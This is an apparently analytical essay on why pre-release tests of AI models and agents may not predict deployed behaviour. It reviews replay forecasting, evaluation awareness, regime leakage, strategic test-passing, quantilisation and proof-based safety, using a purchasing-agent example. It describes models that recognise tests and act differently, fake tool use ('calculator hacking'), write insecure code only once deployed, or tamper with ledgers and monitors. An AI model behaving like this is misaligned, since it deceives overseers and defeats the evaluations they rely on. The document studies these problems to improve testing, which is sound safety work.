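Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Some kinds were disallowed content, such as harassment, and others were misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The behaviours are rare. In live use, GPT-5.4 produced harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in about five.

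They compared the method with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. The set covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI publishes models' results on these tests in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next.

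| Changes in disallowed content | Replayed conversations | Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replays got the direction right for 84% of the changes of at least 1.5 times.

The replays' advantage over the baseline is probably real, but the first row exaggerates it. Three of the baseline's six misses in that row concern extremism, for which every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and the baseline in 7 of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the second row better shows how far it can trust a forecast.

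The replays also predict the rates of behaviours. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. However, much of that correlation may come from lasting differences between behaviours. Harassment is far more common than extremism with every model, so copying the previous model's rates would probably produce a high correlation too. Williams and colleagues tested this copying rule for GPT-5.4. The replays were more accurate than copying for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better overall. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

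The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, improved their method afterwards and registered new ones before looking at the live results. After looking, they corrected two errors that had made their method seem better than it was. The original forecasts did better than Challenging Prompts by a margin that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13). In the final analysis *p* is 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the results.

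The firm wants at most one harmful order in 1,000 (0.1%), so the usefulness of such a forecast depends on how far below that limit it falls. If the forecast is 0.05% and the true rate is 1.75 times as high, which was the average error across models, the agent still meets the limit. If the true rate is five times as high, it is 0.25%, or 2.5 times the limit.

### Why the surroundings caused the largest errors

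Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

A forecast like this can fail because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Since the requests were the same as in live use, any difference from the live rate had to come from the conditions. Comparing this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations isolated the effect of the requests.

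If the surroundings had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator case. They were also the main cause of most of the other large errors.

This makes sense because a replay reproduces the users' words exactly, and the overall mix of requests changes fairly slowly from one model to the next. But the researchers had to rebuild the software that runs the model and the tools it calls. They suspect the main problem was a difference between their software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Such differences especially affect behaviour that involves tools, because what the model does next depends on what the tool returns.

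If the mix of requests in real use differs from the mix in the evaluation, reweighting the results can correct for the difference. Reweighting can't correct for faults in the simulated surroundings, but engineers can often find and repair these before release.

Making evaluations resemble real use is harder for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task and change files as they go. An unreleased agent can't safely use the live tools, so Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate them, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6%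 of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This shows that the simulated tools were adequate for a known model. The figures for the newer GPT-5.5 are only forecasts, so they don't yet show whether the method predicts a new agent's behaviour.

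### What a replay leaves out

A replay covers only the next reply, because the user's later messages were responses to the old model and nobody knows how that user would have responded to the new one. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those conversations were with people seeking help, who have much less reason to adapt than a fraudster does.

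Like any random test, a replay will also miss most very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. The firm would have far less to replay, since three months of purchasing produces only about 13,000 orders.

Old conversations can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of sharing their data. They also warn against applying their results to models with substantially new abilities to act.

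The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers ran it in hindsight and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the search finds everything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

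### From answers in a questionnaire to actions

Most tests resemble live use much less closely than these replays do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the resulting problem the evaluation gap, meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. The report was written with guidance from more than 100 experts and covers evidence published before December 2025. The gap exists partly because tests don't capture the full complexity of real tasks, and partly because AI systems' abilities are uneven. A system may answer expert-level science questions and still fail to count the objects in a picture, so success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones.

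Evaluations may predict behaviour especially poorly when they ask a model what it would do instead of letting it act. One widely used set of tests casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests lack construct validity when used to judge how an agent will behave, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion, for instance, is valid only if people with high scores behave in an extraverted way.

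Inferring an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire requires two assumptions. The model's answers must match what it does once developers connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. Its behaviour must also carry over from the situations in the test to others that it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold, and identify four differences between answering and acting. They are easy to see in the purchasing agent:

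- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might say, "A supplier sends new bank details. Do you pay, or do you phone to check?" In use, the new details might be in the fourteenth message of a long thread, and nothing would mark them as important.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers two answers. The agent can search, write to people, edit the ledger or split an order into several steps that each look harmless.
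- **Interaction.** The questionnaire ends after one answer, but a supplier replies, and the agent has to respond.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold may prompt the agent to make plans and keep notes, which then affect later decisions.

The best evidence that chat tests can miss how models behave as agents comes from experiments in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of the other evidence is less relevant because it concerns ability. For example, a simple scaffold raised one model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but an agent that is better at arithmetic isn't necessarily more willing to do harm.

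Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether questionnaire answers predict how models behave as agents. A direct test would be to give many models the same questionnaire, observe them all as agents and check whether the ones with better answers behave better. The questionnaire might rank models correctly even if it were no use for predicting how often each would fail.

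### Agents in changed surroundings

An agent can also do well on a task in a test but fail at it elsewhere because a small detail has changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured this with agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For each task, they identified something an agent's solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed that detail before a new attempt, without telling the agent, and kept the instructions and the criterion for success the same.

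They tested seven models on three sets of tasks. The average success rate fell from 84% to 53% on one set, from 64% to 38% on another and from 56% to 40% on the third. Performance on the original tasks was not a reliable guide to performance on the altered ones, as three of the models show on the first set:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
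| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |

A firm choosing by results on the original tasks would pick GPT-5.4-mini, but Kimi-2.6 would succeed more often if more than about 12% of the firm's live tasks had changes like these.

Telling the agents what had changed recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so they often had the skill to cope once they knew what was wrong. But agents that noticed the change did not always adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker agents more often repeated the steps that had just failed.

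These figures don't measure how often changes in real use will make an agent fail. Singh and colleagues broke something that a known solution needed, and kept only the altered tasks where that solution no longer worked. Most changes in a real office are probably less disruptive. The comparison between models may also slightly favour GPT-5.5, because the researchers used it to create the altered tasks and dropped any it could not solve. The experiment does show that tests in an unchanging environment don't measure how well an agent adapts to change, which real use may require, and that models differ in this ability.

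Training on altered tasks helped a small model handle new ones. Ordinary training for this kind of work raised the model's success rate from 36% to 57% on the original tasks, but only from 7% to 11% on altered tasks. When half of the training tasks had altered surroundings, its success rate on new altered tasks rose to between 28% and 30%, with little effect on the original ones.

### The test as information

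The agents in these experiments had to work out what had changed around them. An embedded agent can also try to work out whether it is being tested. Alexei, who plays his game from outside, never has this problem. Emmy may have copies, and one might be in a simulated market while another is at work. Even a copy that knew everything about the firm's testing programme would still have to find out which copy it was, which is the kind of question philosophers call self-location.

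Suppose the firm runs 1,000 simulated orders and 10,000 live ones, and they all look alike. An agent that knew these numbers could only assign each order a 1 in 11 chance of being simulated. Now suppose that 30% of simulated orders, but only 1% of live ones, come from suppliers without a website. An agent that also knew these rates could infer that an order from such a supplier had a 75% chance of being a test, since 300 of these orders are simulated and 100 are live.

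Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls testing and live use two regimes, and uses the term "regime leakage" for cues that distinguish them. The paper proposes a limit on how much an agent's average loss can differ between the two. Let *Z* be everything the agent observes and *R* the regime it is in. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. If the regimes are equally likely beforehand and every loss is between 0 and *B*, then

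$$|\text{loss}_{\text{test}} - \text{loss}_{\text{live}}| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If the observations reveal nothing, the agent can't act differently in the two regimes, and the limit is zero.

In practice the formula is of little use for small failure rates. Suppose each harmful order counts as a loss of 1 and the firm wants the two failure rates to be within 0.1 percentage points of each other. For the formula to guarantee this, the agent's observations must reveal less than a millionth of a bit about which regime it is in, when a single bit is enough to identify the regime. The formula can also overstate how much the agent's behaviour could differ. If a cue appeared in one live order in 1,000 and never in the test, the agent could act differently on at most 0.1% of orders, but the formula would allow a difference of 2.6 percentage points.

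A more serious gap in the proof is that it treats each action as equally harmful in both regimes, although the paper's definition lets the harm depend on the regime. Paying a supplier's new account may be harmless in the simulation and disastrous in reality, so the losses can differ greatly even if the agent cannot tell which regime it is in. Preventing leakage can help to keep an agent's behaviour the same, but the firm still needs a simulation in which the same behaviour has the same consequences.

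### Designing tests for a strategic system

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that evaluators should design tests assuming that a system may understand its situation and act strategically. They stress that a system can do this without consciousness or real desires. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Selection can produce similar behaviour without a programmer. In one experiment, researchers tried to breed slowly replicating digital organisms by checking their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

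In the main example, a company plans to use a coding assistant 10,000 times. It first tests the assistant on 1,000 tasks and will release it only if no test reveals insecure code. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code once in use. If no test reveals insecure code, the company's conclusion depends on what it assumes about a misaligned assistant.

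| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, in tests and in use | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| It can't tell tests from use, and has the failure rate that does most harm on average | 37% | 27% |
| It always recognises a test and acts on that knowledge | 100% | 50% |

The clean record is overwhelming evidence under the first assumption but no evidence under the last, where even a million more tests wouldn't help. With the realistic test in the middle row, a misaligned assistant still has a fair chance of passing, but if it does, it writes insecure code only about ten times in 10,000 uses. More tests would lower this number. Kovařík and colleagues also show that even if a system can only sometimes tell tests from use, extra tests may be worthless, depending on where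 the revealing cues occur. An evaluator should therefore check how realistic the tests are before running more.

All three rows assume that the company always notices insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this is often false, since a real evaluator may overlook harm or take it for an honest mistake. They present their models as illustrations and warn against treating the results as facts about real systems.

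Kovařík and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that it would be better to wait for clearer evidence that systems behave strategically. They reply that such behaviour might escape detection and that solutions take time to develop. Another objection is that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from live use. The simulated coding sessions give this view some support, because GPT-5.4 could barely tell them from real ones. However, more capable models will be better both at building realistic tests and at spotting unrealistic ones, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster. A third objection is that any test will fail against a sufficiently advanced system, so work on testing creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

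### How often models recognise a test

How much this matters for current models depends partly on how often they recognise tests, and estimates of that vary greatly with how it is measured. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2, comparing live ChatGPT conversations with ordinary tests, including coding and mathematics problems and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Some of these tests also appear in OpenAI's system cards.

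| Measure | Ordinary tests | Live conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy of the model reads the transcript and classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's written reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The first measure tests whether the model is able to recognise a test. The copy sees the whole transcript and answers a direct question, which is much easier than noticing a test unprompted in the middle of a task. It often relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The other two measures cover only what the model wrote while working, so they miss anything it took into account without writing down. The same model can therefore recognise almost every test when asked, but mention being tested in only a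 few percent of cases.

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the live ones on all three measures. On the first and third, they were much closer to the live ones than any of the ordinary tests were. Realistic material therefore greatly reduces the signs that a conversation is a test, at least when the conversation doesn't involve complex tools.

The last row of the table measures what OpenAI calls metagaming in a March 2026 post on its alignment research blog. This is any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. It is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about who will check its work without deciding whether it is in a test. Its reasoning about what the checkers want can also be wrong.

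OpenAI tracked this reasoning through part of the training of o3, an earlier model. During capability training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight in general increased in capability tests as well. In one alignment test, it rose steadily while the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

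Such reasoning is much rarer in live use. OpenAI confirmed it by hand in about 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations sampled from its staff's coding sessions. The ChatGPT figure is lower than the 0.12% that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, but the figures are hard to compare because the studies counted differently and may have sampled different models.

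### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. If the purchasing agent identified every simulated order but handled each like a live one, the firm's record would be as informative as if the agent had noticed nothing. The firm can therefore treat recognition rates as a sign that its record might be distorted, but not as proof.

OpenAI's results for o3 illustrate the difference. In one test, the model had to fill in a survey about its inclinations and then give a copy of its answers to a safety board. Reasoning about oversight increased during training for ability, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. In two other tests, both rates changed together between a late stage of that training and the released model:

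| Test | Reasoning about oversight | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording values above a permitted limit, under strong pressure to meet a goal | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering questions where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations, and OpenAI cautions that it can't yet tell which is right. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Both measures are higher in the second row, but this alone doesn't establish that one caused the other. However, OpenAI reports that in earlier experiments on o3, statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment" affected how often the model misbehaved.

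To measure whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, an evaluator has to vary the signs that it is a test while keeping the task the same. If a trading agent placed two harmful orders out of 10,000 in an obviously artificial market and twenty out of 10,000 in a realistic one, the firm testing it should distrust the lower rate. Matching results would be less conclusive, because the agent might respond to signs that the firm had overlooked.

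Santos-Grueiro tried a more direct intervention, training a model so that a small classifier can no longer detect the regime (evaluation or deployment) from the model's internal activity. The experiments used two small models that had been deliberately trained to show faults in response to a cue, such as agreeing with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther. The intervention could remove the faults without measurable harm to the models' usefulness. But in one case the fault was still present after the classifier's accuracy had fallen to chance, and in others the fault disappeared although the classifier could still detect the cue. Whether a classifier can detect a cue inside a model is therefore an unreliable guide to how the model will behave. The cues were features such as a persona or a year, so the experiments don't show how the method would work on a model's recognition of real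 tests.

### The dispute over developers' own assessments

Williams and colleagues see the low rates of evaluation awareness in their replays as reassuring evidence that their forecasts are valid. This is reasonable, but it applies only to replayed conversations. They don't extend the claim to traditional alignment tests, which GPT-5.2 could recognise almost every time. They still consider those tests essential for finding rare and severe failures, so developers can't simply replace them with replays.

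Other evidence gives outsiders reason to doubt a good score on the traditional tests. OpenAI says in its own post that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing Redwood Research's work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own work on o3. It also quotes METR's observation that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but was wrong about which organisation was evaluating it. That observation doesn't show whether this awareness affected GPT-5's results.

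Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. They also note that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. This makes developers' assurances difficult to check.

Outsiders can check some of a developer's figures with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their replays with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned actions was 3.1 instead of 2.5, although this difference could be due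 to chance. An independent auditor could probably detect a large discrepancy in a developer's figures this way, but not a small one. The method has not yet been shown to work for agents or for other companies' models.

Williams and colleagues recommend that developers publish their forecasts of misbehaviour rates in system cards, along with the rates they later find in live use. Outsiders could then judge a developer by the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. The record would cover only misbehaviour that graders can detect, and to detect deceptive or strategic behaviour, graders often depend on the model's written reasoning accurately describing what it is doing.

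## Which claims about deployment can be supported despite the gap?

Most firms that buy an agent have no record of past forecasts to rely on, but the purchasing firm still has to decide what it can promise about live orders. It can promise less, restrict what the agent may do, or look for evidence other than test scores. The table compares five ways to support a claim. Each adds an assumption about the environment, and that assumption can fail because the agent is part of the environment.

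| Basis of the claim | What the firm could claim | What it assumes | How embeddedness could break the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stated operating domain | At most one harmful order in 1,000, for office supplies under $100 from approved suppliers | The firm can recognise orders outside these limits, and conditions inside them stay the same | The agent or a supplier changes the conditions |
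| Trusted actions | The agent's choices are not much worse than they look | What was safe when clerks did it is still safe | Sellers adapt to how the agent chooses |
| The agent's world model | The agent will not take a certain action in a certain new situation | The new situation differs from the old one in a known way | One change causes others that nobody listed |
| A proof | No payment exceeds the budget, if the model is correct | The model includes everything that could affect the result | The agent acts through a route that the model omits |
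| Revision during use | Someone will stop the agent before it does much harm | The firm notices failures in time to limit or undo them | The agent affects the monitor, or the harm is permanent |

### A stated operating domain

Developers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets of one city in dry weather. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the domain is part of the safety claim. Extending the claim to other conditions requires new evidence.

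For the purchasing agent, this could mean keeping the test's $100 limit in live use and sending every other kind of untested order to a clerk. The narrower claim then covers only orders where the test and live use overlap.

The firm must keep the agent inside the domain. Suppose it has good evidence that the agent fails on at most 0.05% of orders in the domain, and a program is meant to pass all other orders to a clerk. If 0.5% of the agent's live orders are outside the domain but get past the program, and all of them could be harmful, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.55%. To claim a limit of 0.1%, the firm would have to show that no more than about 0.05% of the agent's live orders are outside the domain. A program can check the price and the supplier's name, but the firm can't limit the domain to honest suppliers, because no program can reliably recognise them.

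Live data from inside a domain can also mislead. California's disengagement reports record how often automated driving stopped during tests on public roads. Lin and colleagues point out that companies choose their own vehicles and routes, so a low count may only reflect easy streets. Federal crash reports do not adjust for how far the cars drove. A better study compared 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers, but the result depends on matching the places and road conditions. By the 3/*n* rule, even if no crashes of a given kind occurred over that distance, the upper limit on their rate would only be one in 2.4 million miles. Showing a difference in the rarest and most severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

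The firm needs the same information about its orders. If the agent placed 1,000 orders in January and 8,000 of the same kind in February, a rise from two harmful orders to four would be an improvement.

An embedded agent can change the conditions that define its domain. If it can edit the list of approved suppliers, approval may be a weaker guarantee after deployment than it was in the test. People can change the conditions too. If a fraudster takes over an approved supplier's email account, the program cannot distinguish the fraudster's emails from the supplier's and treats them as inside the domain.

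### Staying close to trusted actions

The firm could also limit how far the agent departs from what its clerks used to do. This is meant to prevent what Demski and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. In the extremal version, a measure works well among ordinary options, but strong optimization finds options outside the range where it works.

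Suppose a case of paper normally costs between $9 and $11. Within that range, a lower price usually means a better deal. A clerk who compares five offers will rarely see a price outside it. An agent that searches five million offers may find one for $2, which is probably fraudulent. Tests with small catalogues would not reveal this problem, because price is a good guide to every offer in them.

One safeguard is the quantilisation that Everitt and colleagues considered for corrupted rewards. A quantilizer, as its designer Jessica Taylor calls such an agent, would choose at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a trusted distribution, such as the clerks' past choices. Let *V* be how good an action looks, *U* how good it really is, and *c* the average size of the error over the trusted distribution *P*. Then

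$$E_{\text{top } f}\,[V-U] \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\,E_P\,|V-U| \;=\; \frac{c}{f}$$

For example, suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, with *c* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01. Among 10,000 trusted actions, the errors add up to 10, and the quantilizer chooses from the top 100. In the worst case, all the error is in those 100 actions, and they are overrated by an average of 10/100 = 0.1. The firm doesn't need to know which actions have errors. However, *c* has to be the average size of the errors regardless of sign, because overestimates and underestimates could otherwise cancel out.

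The same reasoning puts only a weak limit on the failure rate. A quantilizer takes any given harmful action at most 1/*f* times as often as the trusted distribution does, so the guaranteed limit can never be lower than the trusted distribution's own failure rate. If clerks place harmful orders at a rate of 0.2%, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% could have a failure rate as high as 20%. To guarantee a rate of 0.1%, the clerks' rate would have to be at most one in 100,000. Showing that from a record with no harmful orders would take about 300,000 orders, or six years of purchasing at 200 orders a day.

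The most obvious source of a trusted distribution is a record of what people did, or a model trained to imitate them. The firm could estimate *c* by auditing a random sample of past orders. But the record provides little evidence about jobs that no clerk has done, and the model can add its own errors. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from but do not answer the question. They also worry about the choice of *f*, because lowering it can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

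The guarantee also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose two orders are harmful only together, for example because they commit the firm to goods it can't pay for. If the agent applies the 1% rule to each order separately, the combination can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as it was with the clerks. The agent could apply the rule to a whole month's plan instead, but the firm has records of only a few dozen months.

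Sellers can make the trusted distribution obsolete. Suppose one offer in 1,000 used to be fraudulent. If fraudsters learn that the agent buys from the cheapest 1%, they can price every fraudulent offer to fall in that group, and a tenth of the agent's choices will be frauds, which the bound allows for. But if they also send ten times as many offers, they can fill nearly the whole group, and the old value of *c* no longer applies. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that improves itself or builds another agent also has no special reason to keep the quantilizer.

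### What an agent's world model reveals

If the firm knew the agent's model of how the world works, it might be able to predict what the agent would do in situations no test has covered. This requires the agent to have such a model, and two theorems give conditions under which it must have one.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes near-optimal decisions under a very wide range of distribution shifts, including interventions on each relevant variable. A causal model describes what would happen if something intervened in the environment. If the agent's decisions are optimal, its model is exact. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward but none of the other variables that determine the reward. A forecast of tomorrow's weather meets this condition,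 but a purchase that changes the supplier's stock does not.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that condition. Their agent acts repeatedly and changes the state of its environment. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂* with

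$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In effect, the tester might ask it either to get at most *k* late deliveries in 100 orders or to get more than *k*. A competent agent will pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of *k* at which it switches goals shows how often it expects deliveries to be late. The tester needs only the policy, not access to the agent's internals.

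The estimate can be poor for rare events. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points if a delivery has a 50% chance of being late. If one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, the error is at most 0.47 points, so the estimate could be zero or more than five times the true rate. The theorem guarantees that the agent expects any fraud at all only if the agent keeps δ at 0.1 on goals of more than 2,200 steps. Richens and colleagues note that an agent need not learn about sufficiently unlikely transitions. They also prove that no useful model can be recovered from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

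The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose probabilities never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other state, which rules out permanent harm. A real market may be finite, but it meets none of the other conditions. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption of competence. That is encouraging, but the experiments didn't test the assumptions about the environment.

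### Predicting a choice in an unseen situation

Even if an agent's beliefs about its training environment are correct, they may not determine what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer. Their simplest example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

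| Type | Blood pressure in training | Does A work? | Does B work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Healthy | No | Yes |
| 2 | Unhealthy | No | Yes |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Yes | No |
| 4 | Healthy | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Unhealthy | No | No |

Nobody can see a patient's type, only the blood pressure, the treatment and the result. In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

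Types 1 and 4 already had healthy blood pressure, so the AI knows what happens to them. A works for one of the two types, or 20% of all patients, and B works for both, or 40%. The other 60% of patients never had healthy blood pressure in training. The AI may believe anything from complete failure to complete success about how each treatment would work for them with the second drug:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
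| Success among patients who already had healthy blood pressure | 20% | 40% |
| Possible success among the others | 0–60% | 0–60% |
| Total that the AI might expect | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the training data equally well. With one, the AI expects A to succeed 20% of the time and B 80%, so it chooses B. With the other, it expects A to succeed 80% of the time and B 40%, so it chooses A.

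The observer can rule out A only if B's known lead is larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. Here the lead is 20 percentage points and the share is 60%, so the observer cannot rule out A. If the share were 10% and the lead were the same, the AI would certainly choose B. The result depends on how common the new condition was in training, much as reweighting depends on overlap. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range further.

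These calculations assume that the AI has correct beliefs about the training environment and maximises an outcome that the observer can measure. Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions. If the AI's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, its advantage for B could be as low as −0.55. If it instead pursues a substitute goal that agrees with at least 90% of the measured successes, the lower limit they derive is −0.64. Without any known connection between the two goals, an observer cannot rule anything out. This matters because success in training may not reveal what an AI is pursuing, as it did not for the agent that ran past the coin.

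Another of their theorems, especially relevant to embedded agents, says that an observer who knows which parts of the environment will change but has no idea how can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. A firm that expects suppliers to react to its agent but can't say how is in this position. By contrast, a bank's new payment form is a specific change that the firm could analyse in advance, provided that suppliers and fraudsters don't respond to it.

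A causal model would show how the second drug affects each treatment, but an evaluator can use the 2024 theorem to infer that the agent has such a model only if they already know that it performs well under a wide range of shifts, including shifts like this one. That is most of what the firm wanted to find out. The theorems are more useful for explaining why broad competence requires a world model than for certifying an agent that the firm has tested in one market.

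### Proofs about an explicit model

The firm could write down its own world model instead of trying to infer the agent's. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in that model.

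For the purchasing agent, a simple specification is that total payments never exceed the budget. A payment program can refuse any order that exceeds the remaining balance. If the program is short, an engineer may be able to prove that no sequence of requests makes it overspend. The proof would not depend on what the agent wants or what suppliers write to it.

The other two kinds of harmful order are harder to specify. To specify that the agent never pays the wrong party, the firm needs a rule for identifying the right one, and a bank account number doesn't show who controls the account. To specify that the agent buys only what somebody asked for, the firm needs a mathematical description of what a colleague meant by "the usual folders, but sturdier".

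The obvious objection is that a proof is only as good as its world model. Suppose a proof limits the failure rate to 0.01% in the model, and η is the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of outcomes. Then

$$\text{live failure rate} \;\le\; 0.01\% + \eta$$

To claim a limit of 0.1%, the firm would have to show that η is at most 0.09 percentage points. That would probably take at least as much live evidence as measuring the failure rate directly. If the model omits fraudulent bank details, η may be much larger, and rechecking the proof would not reveal the omission.

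Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that the model will be imperfect. They want it to represent uncertainty explicitly, including uncertainty that a single probability can't capture, as in infra-Bayesianism. People could then inspect and criticise its assumptions. The system could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer mode when they disagree. These measures work well when the model can allow for almost anything. For example, the budget proof assumes nothing about which messages suppliers send, so a surprising message can't invalidate it. The measures work less well when a proof depends on how people usually behave.

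An embedded agent may also affect the world in ways the model leaves out. The budget proof assumes that only the payment program can change the balance. If the agent can edit the ledger or persuade a colleague to raise the limit, the program will work as designed but use the wrong balance or limit. In the Hugging Face incident, a sandbox meant to isolate the agents failed in much the same way.

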